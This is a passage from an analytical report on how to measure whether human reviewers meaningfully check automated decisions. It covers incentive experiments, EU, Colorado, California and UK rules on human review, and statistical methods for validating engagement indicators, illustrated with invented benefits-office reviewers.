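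AI's accuracy ≥ reviewer's own accuracy − *K*/*x*

If avoiding the effort of engaging is worth a twentieth of what a reviewer has at stake, the reviewer will accept a system up to five percentage points less accurate than they are. The reviewer then relies too much on the system without having any bias or false belief.

Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify up to 30 distorted photographs in five minutes. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they chose to work out the answer themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving a picture themselves when the AI had low confidence.

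| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every picture | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced acceptance but hardly changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as statistically significant, but standardised differences of about 0.1 between groups of 60 would ordinarily be well within the range expected by chance. The targeted bonus looked more useful on pictures that people tend to classify better than the AI does, where accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% in the group without a bonus.

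Some participants admitted choosing "solve" just to collect the bonus. With a bonus on every picture, 45% of the self-solved answers matched the AI's, compared with 17% without a bonus. That gap probably overstates how often people gamed the bonus. Without one, people would mainly solve pictures where they doubted the AI. A bonus also gives them a reason to solve the other pictures, where honest answers often match the AI's.

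Bonuses for accuracy also become expensive as systems improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Suppose a check in the benefits office catches 80% of errors and takes effort that the reviewer values at £4. When 5% of flags are wrong, the bonus for a correct decision must exceed £100 to make checking worthwhile (4 / (0.05 × 0.8)). When 0.5% are wrong, it must exceed £1,000.

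Paying reviewers to catch planted errors would avoid this problem. If one flag in 20 were planted, a reward of just over £100 per catch would justify the same effort and cost the office about £4 a claim on average, however accurate the system became. The office would also have to deduct money for false alarms, because otherwise reviewers could collect every reward by overriding everything.

### Whose costs count

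The cost-benefit view explains why people disengage, but it does not show that disengaging is acceptable. Lijo notes that errors often harm someone other than the person responsible for checking. The reviewer does the work of checking, while the claimant bears most of the loss from a missed error.

Suppose a missed error costs the reviewer only £20, because few claimants appeal. If a check costs £4 and catches 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only when more than 25% of flags are wrong. Once the claimant's £900 loss is counted, checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.6% are wrong. Between those two rates, it is in the reviewer's interest to confirm a flag unread, even though the office should want it checked. At a 5% error rate, every ordinary flag falls in this range.

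The loss is also hard to price when it includes hunger or an eviction. The office can instead calculate the smallest loss that would justify a check, which is £100 at a 5% error rate. An eviction is clearly worse than a £100 loss, even if its exact price is unknown.

### Error rates that nobody knows

The rule also requires an error rate, and an office that rarely checks its flags does not have one. In Lijo's model, underestimating the error rate tenfold loses up to 33.5 minutes per case, while overestimating it tenfold loses 7. A reviewer who is unsure should therefore lean towards checking.

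An office also has to audit many cases to show that a system is safe to leave unchecked. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%, it needs to audit about 67 cases and find no errors. To be equally confident that the rate is below the benefits office's threshold of 0.6%, it needs about 540 error-free cases.

An average error rate can hide the cases where checking is worthwhile. Suppose 100 of the office's 1,000 flags involve irregular income, and 46 of those are wrong, compared with only 4 of the other 900. The overall error rate is still 5%, but a £4 check is worth its cost only for the irregular-income group. To sort claims into these groups, someone has to look at each one or trust the system's own labels.

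A single check can also have value beyond preventing an error in that case. It adds to what the office knows about the error rate, and it gives the reviewer some of the practice that, Mitchell and colleagues argue, automation takes away. A reviewer who checked only the cases that justified the effort on their own might be too out of practice to check them.

### A duty to each claimant

Some people would reject the calculation even with perfect figures. An argument from duty runs as follows:

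1. A refusal is an act against a particular person, who is owed consideration of their own circumstances.
2. Time saved on other people's claims does not compensate someone whom the office wrongly refuses.
3. Under the checking rule, the office knowingly leaves some refusals unread because errors among similar claims are rare.
4. The rule therefore permits the office to deny some people the consideration it owes them.

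In the table's group with one steady wage, for example, four in every thousand flags are wrong. Under the rule, reviewers would have no chance of noticing these errors, and the four claimants would each lose £900 because their claims resemble other people's.

A defender of the rule can reply that reviewers' time is limited, whatever the office owes claimants. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 flags takes 167 hours. Reviewers who spend those hours on claimants with steady wages can't spend them on claims from the day the payroll feed failed, where a wrong refusal is fifty times as likely, and the office owes those claimants consideration too. But this reply depends on the number of reviewers and flags being fixed, and the office could hire more staff or let the system refuse fewer people.

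The office can partly reconcile the two positions by guaranteeing everyone a minimum check and using the rule to allocate the remaining time. Spending one minute on the payslip for each of the 1,000 flags would take about 17 hours. The rule can help the office choose a minimum check that catches as many errors as possible, but it cannot be used to determine how much consideration a person is owed when the expected benefit of a check doesn't justify the time it takes.

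## What regulators accept as evidence of human review

Some legal systems already give claimants rights regardless of whether checking their case is worthwhile. In Europe, and from January 2027 in California and Colorado, a person's rights can depend on whether somebody meaningfully reviewed an automated decision about them. An organisation may have to prove that this review took place. It can't present the reviewer's thoughts as evidence, so lawmakers have had to choose indicators. Most have chosen facts about the reviewer's position, such as authority and training, rather than the number of errors the reviewer catches.

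### "Solely automated" decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

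Refusing a benefit has legal effects, so whether Article 22 applies to the benefits office's refusal depends on the word "solely". In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected the literal reading, under which a single click by a reviewer would take the refusal outside the article. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and routinely applying automated profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count as involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage.

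A reviewer's authority is easy to document, but "actual influence on the result" is a poor test of engagement because a careful reviewer has no reason to change the result when a flag is correct.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to an earlier stage of the decision, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores loan applicants for lenders. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led the lender to refuse a loan almost every time. How closely decisions follow scores is good evidence of whether the score determines the outcome, but like an approval rate, it reveals little about how much a reviewer engaged with the case.

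### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the main provisions on oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

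Developers and employers can supply all of these things before a reviewer sees any cases. The benefits office could probably satisfy Article 26 with a trained and authorised reviewer who has never caught an error. Article 14 comes closest to regulating what reviewers do in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In most such cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

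EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. It will therefore be some time before enforcement shows what authorities accept as proof of effective oversight.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a more concrete list of controls in May 2026. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is a self-assessment tool for those institutions. Several of its controls would produce evidence about what reviewers do:

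- The institution defines performance indicators for oversight, such as the error-detection rate and override frequency, and reports them to management.
- It measures operators' average reaction time.
- It sets a maximum workload for each shift and gives operators no other tasks while they oversee the system.
- It regularly injects anomalies and records how accurately and quickly operators respond.
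- It periodically tests operators' decisions without the system's help.
- It audits a set share of decision logs, for example 10%, covering different types of outcome.

The error-detection rate and override frequency are much more useful together than separately. If an audit has also shown what share of flags are wrong, the office can combine the three figures to estimate how often a reviewer overrides correct flags.

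A 10% sample of one month's flags would contain too few wrong ones to assess a reviewer, but a year's samples would contain about 60. The workload limit is easier to apply. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer can complete at most 45 in a 7.5-hour shift, and an inspector could compare that limit with the number of claims each reviewer closed.

The EDPS recommends a formal procedure for resolving disagreements, including those between a person and a system that reports high confidence in its output. This control could discourage overrides. If the benefits office sent every such disagreement to a senior manager, reviewers would have an incentive to accept flags, just as they do when only overrides need written reasons.

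The EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal compliance test and does not determine when the law requires oversight, so an institution could satisfy every item and still break the law. The EDPS also warns that a system needing frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is deficient, and that institutions should not deploy it until they have addressed the risks.

This warning makes override frequency harder to interpret as a measure of performance. DLA Piper notes that a high rate may point to a badly calibrated system, poor training or a confusing interface. The EDPS does not say how many interventions count as frequent. In the benefits office, a perfect reviewer would intervene in only 5% of cases, even though the system wrongly proposes to refuse 50 people a month.

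The checklist builds on the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. One of the EDPS's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS was offering practical advice, not interpreting the law, but Colorado's regulations contain a similar presumption.

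### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, passed in May 2026, covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. A tool meets this standard if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. On 19 November the state's Department of Law adopted rules on how to determine whether a tool meets it.

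Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text as it applies to hiring. The rules presume material influence if a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. An employer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that:

- the decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the automated tool);
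- the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- the decision-maker had the authority to conduct their own review;
- the decision-maker had expertise in the subject;
- the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

The rules include an example in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer could not rebut it if the manager had hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

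Most of this evidence shows engagement better than it rules out the score's influence. A manager might interview two candidates thoroughly, find them equally good, and hire the one with the higher score. The score would then have decided who got the job, even though the manager was engaged. A judgement recorded before the manager saw the score would be more direct evidence, because it could be compared with the final decision. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), one of two standards Colorado considered in August expressly allowed employers to rebut the presumption in this way.

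A decision that contradicts the score is fairly good evidence that the employer did not simply follow the tool in that case, but it doesn't show that anyone thought about the candidate. A recruiter who rejected recommendations at random, as Colin does in the benefits office, could produce many such decisions.

The evidence also needs to concern the person affected by the decision. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer that receives several hundred applications, ranks them with AI and mainly interviews the highest-scoring candidates. Notes from those interviews would show that the manager considered applicants near the top of the list, but not that anyone considered those near the bottom. If the manager claimed to have read every application, the employer's records might contradict this.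 For example, reading 300 applications in an eight-hour day leaves 96 seconds for each.

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at a public hearing in October disagreed about cases in which the tool and an independent reviewer reach the same result. Some wanted the test to depend on actual reliance, while others supported the presumption. Agreement can result from either careful review or rubber-stamping, so someone has to bear the risk when the two can't be distinguished. It seems reasonable to place that risk on the employer, because a rejected applicant cannot record what the manager read. But careful employers who keep poor records will then be treated like careless ones.

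Someone who receives an adverse decision influenced by a covered tool can request "meaningful human review". According to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026), the Act requires the reviewer to have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. Staney reports that the employer must finish the review within 45 days and that AI "may not assist" in it, which at least prevents a second tool from writing the reviewer's reasons.

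Companies must provide human review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the relevant factors, including potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review and whether qualified staff are available. These factors resemble the stakes and costs in the checking rule, but a company that declines a review must justify doing so with specific evidence.

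The rules have yet to be tested. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that a court order bars the state from enforcing the Act until 14 days after a judge rules on an expected motion by the AI company xAI, which is challenging the law. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and until 2030 companies will generally have 60 days to correct a violation before facing penalties. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that, according to the Department of Law, the Act does not apply to state and local governments, so it would not cover a public benefits office.

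### Human involvement in California and the UK

California's rules apply only when a business uses a tool to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the tool's output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

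A business that meets this test falls outside California's rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, the same business would start with a presumption against it if the reviewer had seen a score. The two states also emphasise different kinds of knowledge. A recruiter who has hired nurses for 20 years has the subject expertise that counts in Colorado, but she would probably fail California's test if she didn't know whether a score of 70 was a percentage, a ranking or a probability.

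The UK has its own version of Article 22, which Parliament rewrote in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful" by the reviewer's time, training or authority, though ministers can make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The UK definition can therefore fit many kinds of work, but the Act gives employers much less guidance than Colorado's rules on what records to keep.

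### Conditions or performance

These rules mix evidence about the conditions in which reviewers work with evidence about their performance. The table separates performance into reviewers' actions and the results they achieve.

| Source of the test | Conditions | What the reviewer does | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | Authority, competence | Considers all relevant data | Actual influence on the outcome |
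| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Training, authority, support, a system people can oversee | Two people confirm biometric matches | – |
| EDPS checklist | Training, authority, workload limits | Reaction time, overrides | Error detection, unaided tests |
| Colorado's presumption | Time, authority, expertise | Independently reviews other information | Decision that contradicts the output |
| California | Authority, knowledge of the output | Reviews and analyses the output and other information | – |
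| UK | None specified | "Meaningful" involvement | – |

The case for testing the conditions of review is partly practical, because inspectors can check them before a system harms anyone and employers can know in advance what they must provide. Such tests also make the organisation that sets the workload responsible, rather than a reviewer who has ten seconds for each claim.

Regulators can conclude that human review is ineffective without studying the reviewers' behaviour if the reviewers lack the power to intervene. When the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS. The group could not have provided effective oversight, however carefully its members thought about the grades.

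Proof that reviewers had time, information and authority is weak evidence that they reviewed well. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had authority, training and extra information, and Anthropic's testers were free to refuse any command, yet most of them did badly. An office that had to prove only that it met these conditions could pass even if its reviewers did as badly.

The EDPS's own definition supports measuring performance, since oversight counts as "meaningful" only if the person's active involvement improves the system's decisions. A performance measure is closer to what a claimant needs, and it would also allow for differences between reviewers. The expert who needs only four seconds per claim would pass a test of error detection, but a rule requiring ten minutes per claim would count against her.

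But testing results requires knowing which decisions were right. That is feasible for household income but much harder for hiring, where nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Small organisations would also struggle to collect enough cases, and a reviewer's average results can't settle a dispute about one claim.

Participants at the Colorado hearing asked whether to judge a requested review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Judging it by changed outcomes would be a mistake, because a law that credited only reversals would encourage reviewers to reverse correct decisions.

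For a single disputed decision, the most useful evidence is probably what the reviewer examined and wrote down at the time, as in Colorado's requirement of an independent review. An office that handles thousands of similar claims can also plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them, and have assessors decide a sample of claims again. A regulator would therefore have good reason to reject training certificates and job descriptions if they were the office's only proof of human review.

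## Combining the measures in one framework

Every indicator of engagement has alternative explanations, but these differ between indicators. A long review may include a phone call, and a caught error may be a lucky guess. Neither explains why a reviewer regularly opens the payslip, catches errors that only the payslip reveals, and leaves similar correct flags alone. An office can therefore learn more from a planned combination of measures than from any single one.

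Cognitive science contributes models of how people gather evidence and decide, along with tests that separate the ability to spot errors from a general readiness to object. Human-computer interaction contributes interfaces that log what reviewers open, and observation methods that help explain the logs. Behavioural economics adds a benchmark for how much checking a claim warrants, and experiments on whether people check more carefully when the stakes are higher.

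Researchers often use an incomplete set of measures even when they study only decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on AI advice, lists 13 papers that measured overreliance but only eight that measured underreliance, the rejection of correct recommendations. An office that tracked only overreliance would know how often its staff caught wrong recommendations (hits) but not how often they raised false alarms.

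### A procedure in eight steps

The benefits office could combine the measures as follows:

1. **Name the judgement and the error classes.** Reviewers must judge whether a household qualifies under the current rules. In this example, the system makes two kinds of mistake: it counts back payments as wages, and it applies last year's housing rules.
2. **List the diagnostic evidence.** Experienced assessors agree on what a competent check needs. For income claims, this is the payslip, the bank statement and the rule on back payments. For housing claims, it is the rent letter and this year's housing rules.
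3. **Log reviews against that list.** The software records what share of the listed items each reviewer opens, separately for income and housing claims.
4. **Plant errors among clean cases.** Over six months, each reviewer receives 60 planted errors of each kind and 200 clean cases of each kind.
5. **Vary the stakes or the system's reliability.** The office announces that both mistakes have become more common, and makes this true by planting 30 more of each within a month, along with 200 more clean cases.
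6. **Have experts code a sample of reasoning.** Two coders, who don't know the test results, study 40 replayed sessions per reviewer and decide whether the reviewer considered another explanation for the flag.
7. **Compare reviewers with their own baselines.** The office looks at how each person's time, evidence and self-ratings differ between kinds of claim.
8. **Validate against later outcomes.** Assessors decide a sample of ordinary claims again, to see whether the test results hold outside the test.

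The coders in step 6 should work separately on at least part of the sample. In the coding-agent experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.63 between their two coders. That level of agreement is high enough to be useful for comparing groups of sessions, but too low to establish what happened in a single session.

The same experiment supports step 7, because its thoroughness ratings were informative only when comparing one person's tasks with each other. Participants rated their checking as more thorough on tasks where they spent more time (a correlation of 0.26) or ran the code more often (0.16) than was usual for them. Even the larger correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation, so a change in someone's ratings is little more than a reason to look at the logs.

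Assessors would need about 130 hours to decide the 780 test cases from scratch, at ten minutes per case. The office could get more use from that work by giving every reviewer the same cases.

### Two reviewers with a 96% approval rate

Irene and Samir are invented reviewers who each approve 96% of the system's ordinary flags. The table shows their results before the announcement in step 5.

| Measure | Irene | Samir |
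|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 96% | 96% |
| Average review time | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Listed evidence opened, income claims | 90% | 85% |
| Listed evidence opened, housing claims | 15% | 70% |
| Planted back payments caught | 54 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Planted housing errors caught | 6 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Clean cases overridden | 6 of 400 | 12 of 400 |
| Sensitivity (d′), both kinds together | 2.17 | 1.04 |
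| Considered another explanation, income claims | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Considered another explanation, housing claims | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average self-rated thoroughness (out of 5) | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Irene is better than Samir at telling wrong flags from right ones. Her d′ is 1.13 higher, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.7. If the ordinary queue contains the same mix of errors, she leaves 25 wrong refusals standing in every 1,000 flags, and Samir leaves 40. She makes about 961 correct decisions and he makes about 932, compared with 950 for someone who confirms every flag. Samir's reviews therefore make the office's decisions less accurate, although the office might still value them if it considers a wrong refusal at least 2.9 times as bad as a wrong payment.

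The announcement helps explain their misses. Afterwards, Irene caught 21 of 30 housing errors, while her false alarm rate rose only from 1.5% to 3%. If that rate was the same for both kinds of claim, her d′ for housing errors rose from 0.89 to 2.41. She evidently could find these errors but had seldom looked for them, and the log of unopened rent letters is further evidence of this.

Samir caught 4 of 30 back payments after the announcement, while his false alarms doubled to 6%. His d′ for back payments was 0.60 before and 0.44 afterwards, a difference well within chance. He had become more willing to object but no better at recognising the error. He was already opening the payslip and considering other explanations, so he probably needs to learn how payslips show arrears rather than be warned to pay attention.

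Under the definition of engagement used here, Samir was engaged with the housing claims and Irene mostly wasn't. He opened far more of the relevant evidence than she did and usually considered whether the flag had another explanation. Both were engaged with the income claims, but only Irene was effective on them.

Samir's extra five minutes may reflect slow reading, and his higher thoroughness ratings may reflect generous scoring, since comparisons between people are unreliable. The results also don't show how either reviewer would handle a third kind of error, or whether either of them thought about a particular claimant.

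Irene's neglect of housing claims may have been reasonable. Under the checking rule, a £4 check is worthwhile only if more than about 0.6% of flags are wrong. If real housing errors are rarer than that, the office planted far more errors than Irene had reason to expect. The office needs to know the real error rate before it criticises her.

Step 8 could supply that rate, and some checks need far fewer cases than others. The planted-error results predict that 2.6% of the refusals Irene confirms are wrong, compared with 4.2% for Samir. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, assessors would have to re-decide about 2,100 of each reviewer's confirmed refusals. But the results also predict that 64% of Irene's overrides are right, compared with 26% of Samir's, and assessors could detect that difference with about two dozen overrides from each. If the overrides didn't fit the prediction,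 that would suggest the office's planted errors differ from real ones.

### Why one score hides the difference

A manager may want a single engagement score for each reviewer. A common method is to express each measure in standard deviations above or below the office average, then take the mean.

| Measure | Irene | Samir |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| Listed evidence opened | −0.4 | +0.6 |
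| Self-rated thoroughness | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| Sensitivity | +1.1 | −0.8 |
| Share of overrides that were right | +1.2 | −0.9 |
| **Average** | **+0.1** | **+0.1** |

Irene and Samir get the same score, but that depends on the weights the manager chose. Doubling the weight of sensitivity would put Irene ahead, and doubling the weight of review time would put Samir ahead. The score also doesn't show the office how to help them. Irene should look at housing evidence more often, while Samir needs training on payslips.

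In the coding-agent experiment, the share of silent defects that participants recognised rose from 31% to 54% between the two rounds. After allowing for differences between tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found clear improvements only in recognising and resolving defects. The increases in relevant checks and revealing evidence could have been due to chance. A score that averaged all these stages would have shown some improvement, but not where it occurred.

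### Latent-variable models

Averaging is sensible when several measures are imperfect readings of the same thing, like three bathroom scales that each give a slightly different weight. A **latent-variable model** tests whether the measures behave that way. It treats engagement as a quantity nobody can observe and assumes that each indicator depends on it:

indicator = usual value + loading × engagement + everything else

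An indicator's **loading** is how strongly it rises with engagement. If the indicators are in standard units and engagement is the only thing they share, the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings.

In a hypothetical study of many reviewers, the share of evidence opened correlates 0.42 with coded reasoning and 0.35 with sensitivity, and coded reasoning correlates 0.30 with sensitivity. Loadings on a single common factor of 0.7 for evidence opened, 0.6 for coded reasoning and 0.5 for sensitivity reproduce all three correlations (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, for example). This agreement is weak evidence for a common factor, because an analyst can nearly always find three loadings that fit three positive correlations.

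Adding review time as a fourth indicator makes the test harder to pass. If review time has a correlation of 0.28 with evidence opened, its loading must be 0.4, and the model predicts a correlation of 0.20 between review time and sensitivity. If many reviewers resembled Irene and Samir, the actual correlation might be −0.20. In that case, one underlying quantity could not explain all four indicators, and the office would have no good reason to average them.

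A model can fit well without showing what the underlying quantity is. Experience with benefits law, as well as engagement, could lead people to open the right documents, reason well and catch errors, so an analyst who labels the quantity "engagement" is interpreting the result.

Fitting these models also requires data from many people, and analysts often ask for at least 200. With 16 reviewers, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.69, which is too wide for a useful test. With 200, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.42. The office has thousands of claims per reviewer, so it could instead model how each person's indicators change together from claim to claim. It could then compare each reviewer with their own baseline, but it would still know little about why the 16 reviewers differ from one another.

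### The multitrait-multimethod check

Two measures can agree because they share a method. For example, people who give high ratings on one questionnaire may give high ratings on the next, regardless of what it measures. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the **multitrait-multimethod matrix** to detect this. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare the correlations among all the resulting measures.

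*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of earlier experiments, lists workload, time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence among the influences on reliance other than trust. Any of these could be mistaken for engagement, or the lack of it, in an office's data, so the choice of second trait matters. The invented figures below use workload as the second trait. The logged measure of engagement is the share of listed evidence opened, and that of workload is the number of claims waiting.

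| | Engagement, self-rated | Workload, self-rated | Engagement, logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, self-rated | 0.55 | | |
| Engagement, logged | 0.25 | 0.15 | |
| Workload, logged | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Self-rated engagement has a correlation of 0.55 with self-rated workload but only 0.25 with logged engagement. It should agree most with logged engagement, because both are meant to measure the same trait. The engagement questionnaire may instead be measuring how busy people feel or how generously they rate. The logged measure does better, since it agrees slightly more with self-rated engagement than with either measure of workload.

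With 200 reviewers, the intervals for the two key correlations would be about 0.12 to 0.38 and 0.45 to 0.64, so the problem would be clear. Sixteen reviewers would be far too few. Statistical models that separate the effects of trait and method usually need three traits and three methods, so nine measures per person. Several benefits agencies would probably have to share data.

Workload is hard to measure with one method. In *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026), 29 people answered questions while the researchers varied difficulty and time pressure. Their ratings of stress and difficulty varied in ways that the assigned conditions did not capture. An office that knew only how many claims a reviewer had waiting could therefore misjudge how demanding the reviewer found the work.

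### Published proposals

Other groups have proposed frameworks for human oversight, but none of those discussed here has been validated as a measure of reviewers' engagement. Sterz and colleagues, for example, set out conditions under which a person can oversee a system effectively, but they include no instrument for measuring whether that person does so.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a broader way to organise oversight. They distinguish the task, such as a radiologist using an AI tool to read a scan, from the oversight of that task. Oversight can happen in real time, as when someone corrects a single output, or at a systemic level, as when a developer notices results getting worse over many cases. A third layer enforces legal and contractual duties.

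They treat monitoring as signal detection, with three preconditions: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. These preconditions help locate the failures in the benefits office. A payslip missing from the software would be a failure of availability. Irene's unopened rent letters were a failure of detection, and Samir's misread payslips were a failure of interpretation.

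Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who oversees what, and how. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The exercise suggests the template is useful for planning, but it did not test whether organisations that complete it miss fewer errors. Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight among the problems still to be solved.

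The framework came out of a 2025 seminar, reported by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. A working group there suggested measures for the organisation, its overseers, the AI system and the supporting technology. For example, it suggested comparing the system's performance with and without oversight, which is how the office found that Samir's reviews lowered accuracy. The participants also planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable.

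Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, have a more ambitious plan for measuring thought itself. They would combine four methods:

- **gaze transition entropy**, which measures how unpredictably the eyes move between areas of the screen;
- changes in pupil size during a task;
- functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track blood oxygen near the surface of the brain;
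- drift-diffusion models, fitted to everyone's decisions together so that each person's estimates draw on the whole group's data.

Gaze transition entropy has a simple definition. Let *p*(*i*) be the share of moves that start from area *i*, and *p*(*j*|*i*) the share of those moves that go to area *j*:

entropy = −Σ *p*(*i*) Σ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*)

On a screen with four areas, a reviewer who always looks at them in the same order has an entropy of 0 bits. One who moves at random to any of the other three areas scores 1.58 bits, the maximum if we count only moves between areas. An expert with a fixed routine could therefore score 0, and a confused novice could score close to the maximum. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that high entropy can mean either effort or confusion, and propose using pupil and brain measurements to tell them apart.

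Xu and colleagues expect this combination to provide a "ground truth" for cognitive effort, but their article is a perspective piece with three untested hypotheses and no data from reviewers. Pupil size and brain activity may also rise with confusion, which can take effort. Effort would be the wrong target in any case, because Samir could work very hard on a payslip he doesn't know how to read. They also count a one-click acceptance as a failure even when the answer is right, which would penalise an expert who recognises a sound flag at a glance.

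Evidence on simpler sensors is discouraging. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) compared people working with and without a language model on four tasks. AI help improved the work on two of them, but neither the task nor the help had a significant effect on heart rate, heart-rate variability or skin conductance. These results don't rule out the brain and pupil measures that Xu and colleagues favour. Outside the laboratory, though, they would instead use logs of hesitation, evidence opened and the complexity of written objections. They say these substitutes still need validation.

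The coding-agent experiment comes closest to testing a combined framework. Dissanayake and colleagues compared logs, coded checks, self-ratings, gaze and bodily signals with whether people resolved known defects. In a model that allowed for repeated tasks by the same person, time on task was clearly associated with success (an odds ratio of 5.3, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 11.4, where 1 means no association). The association for eye fixations was uncertain (1.7, with an interval of 0.9 to 3.2). With 36 programmers and six short tasks, the experiment provides partial support for a few of the measures, but not enough to validate a procedure for benefits reviewers.

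*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) records people's expertise, trust and comfort with delegation before a task, and treats engagement, mental load and understanding as results of doing it. An office that kept the two groups of measures separate would be less likely to mistake Irene's knowledge of payslips for effort on a particular claim. The study is exploratory and leaves large confirmatory tests to later work.

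### When indicators become targets

If an office rewards reviewers for an indicator, their scores on it may rise without more engagement. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them for control.

If the office required staff to override 5% of flags, Irene would need about ten more overrides in every 1,000. If she chose them at random from the refusals she now confirms, she would correct an error only about once in four months and reverse nearly ten correct decisions a month. If the office set a minimum review time of five minutes, she could leave each file open for two more minutes, which would add 33 hours of waiting a month without any more checking. Reviewers could also open every listed document without reading it, or have a language model write their reasons.

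One reply is that some measures are harder to fake. To raise d′, a reviewer has to catch more planted errors without overriding more clean cases, which is close to what the office wants. But reviewers can still warn each other about planted errors or look only for the kinds that the office plants.

Combining measures can also make gaming easier to notice. Irene's idle waiting would raise her review time but leave her evidence, reasoning and sensitivity unchanged. The office could compare how the indicators relate before and after it introduces a target. If longer reviews used to go with more relevant evidence and no longer do, the target has probably made review time a less reliable indicator.

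Doing more than the required minimum can be a sign of engagement. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants had to examine the assumptions behind at least one step of an AI-generated plan. On average they examined several, which the researchers took as a sign that people weren't just trying to get past the prompt. If an employer rewarded people for examining extra steps, that measure would stop being informative too.

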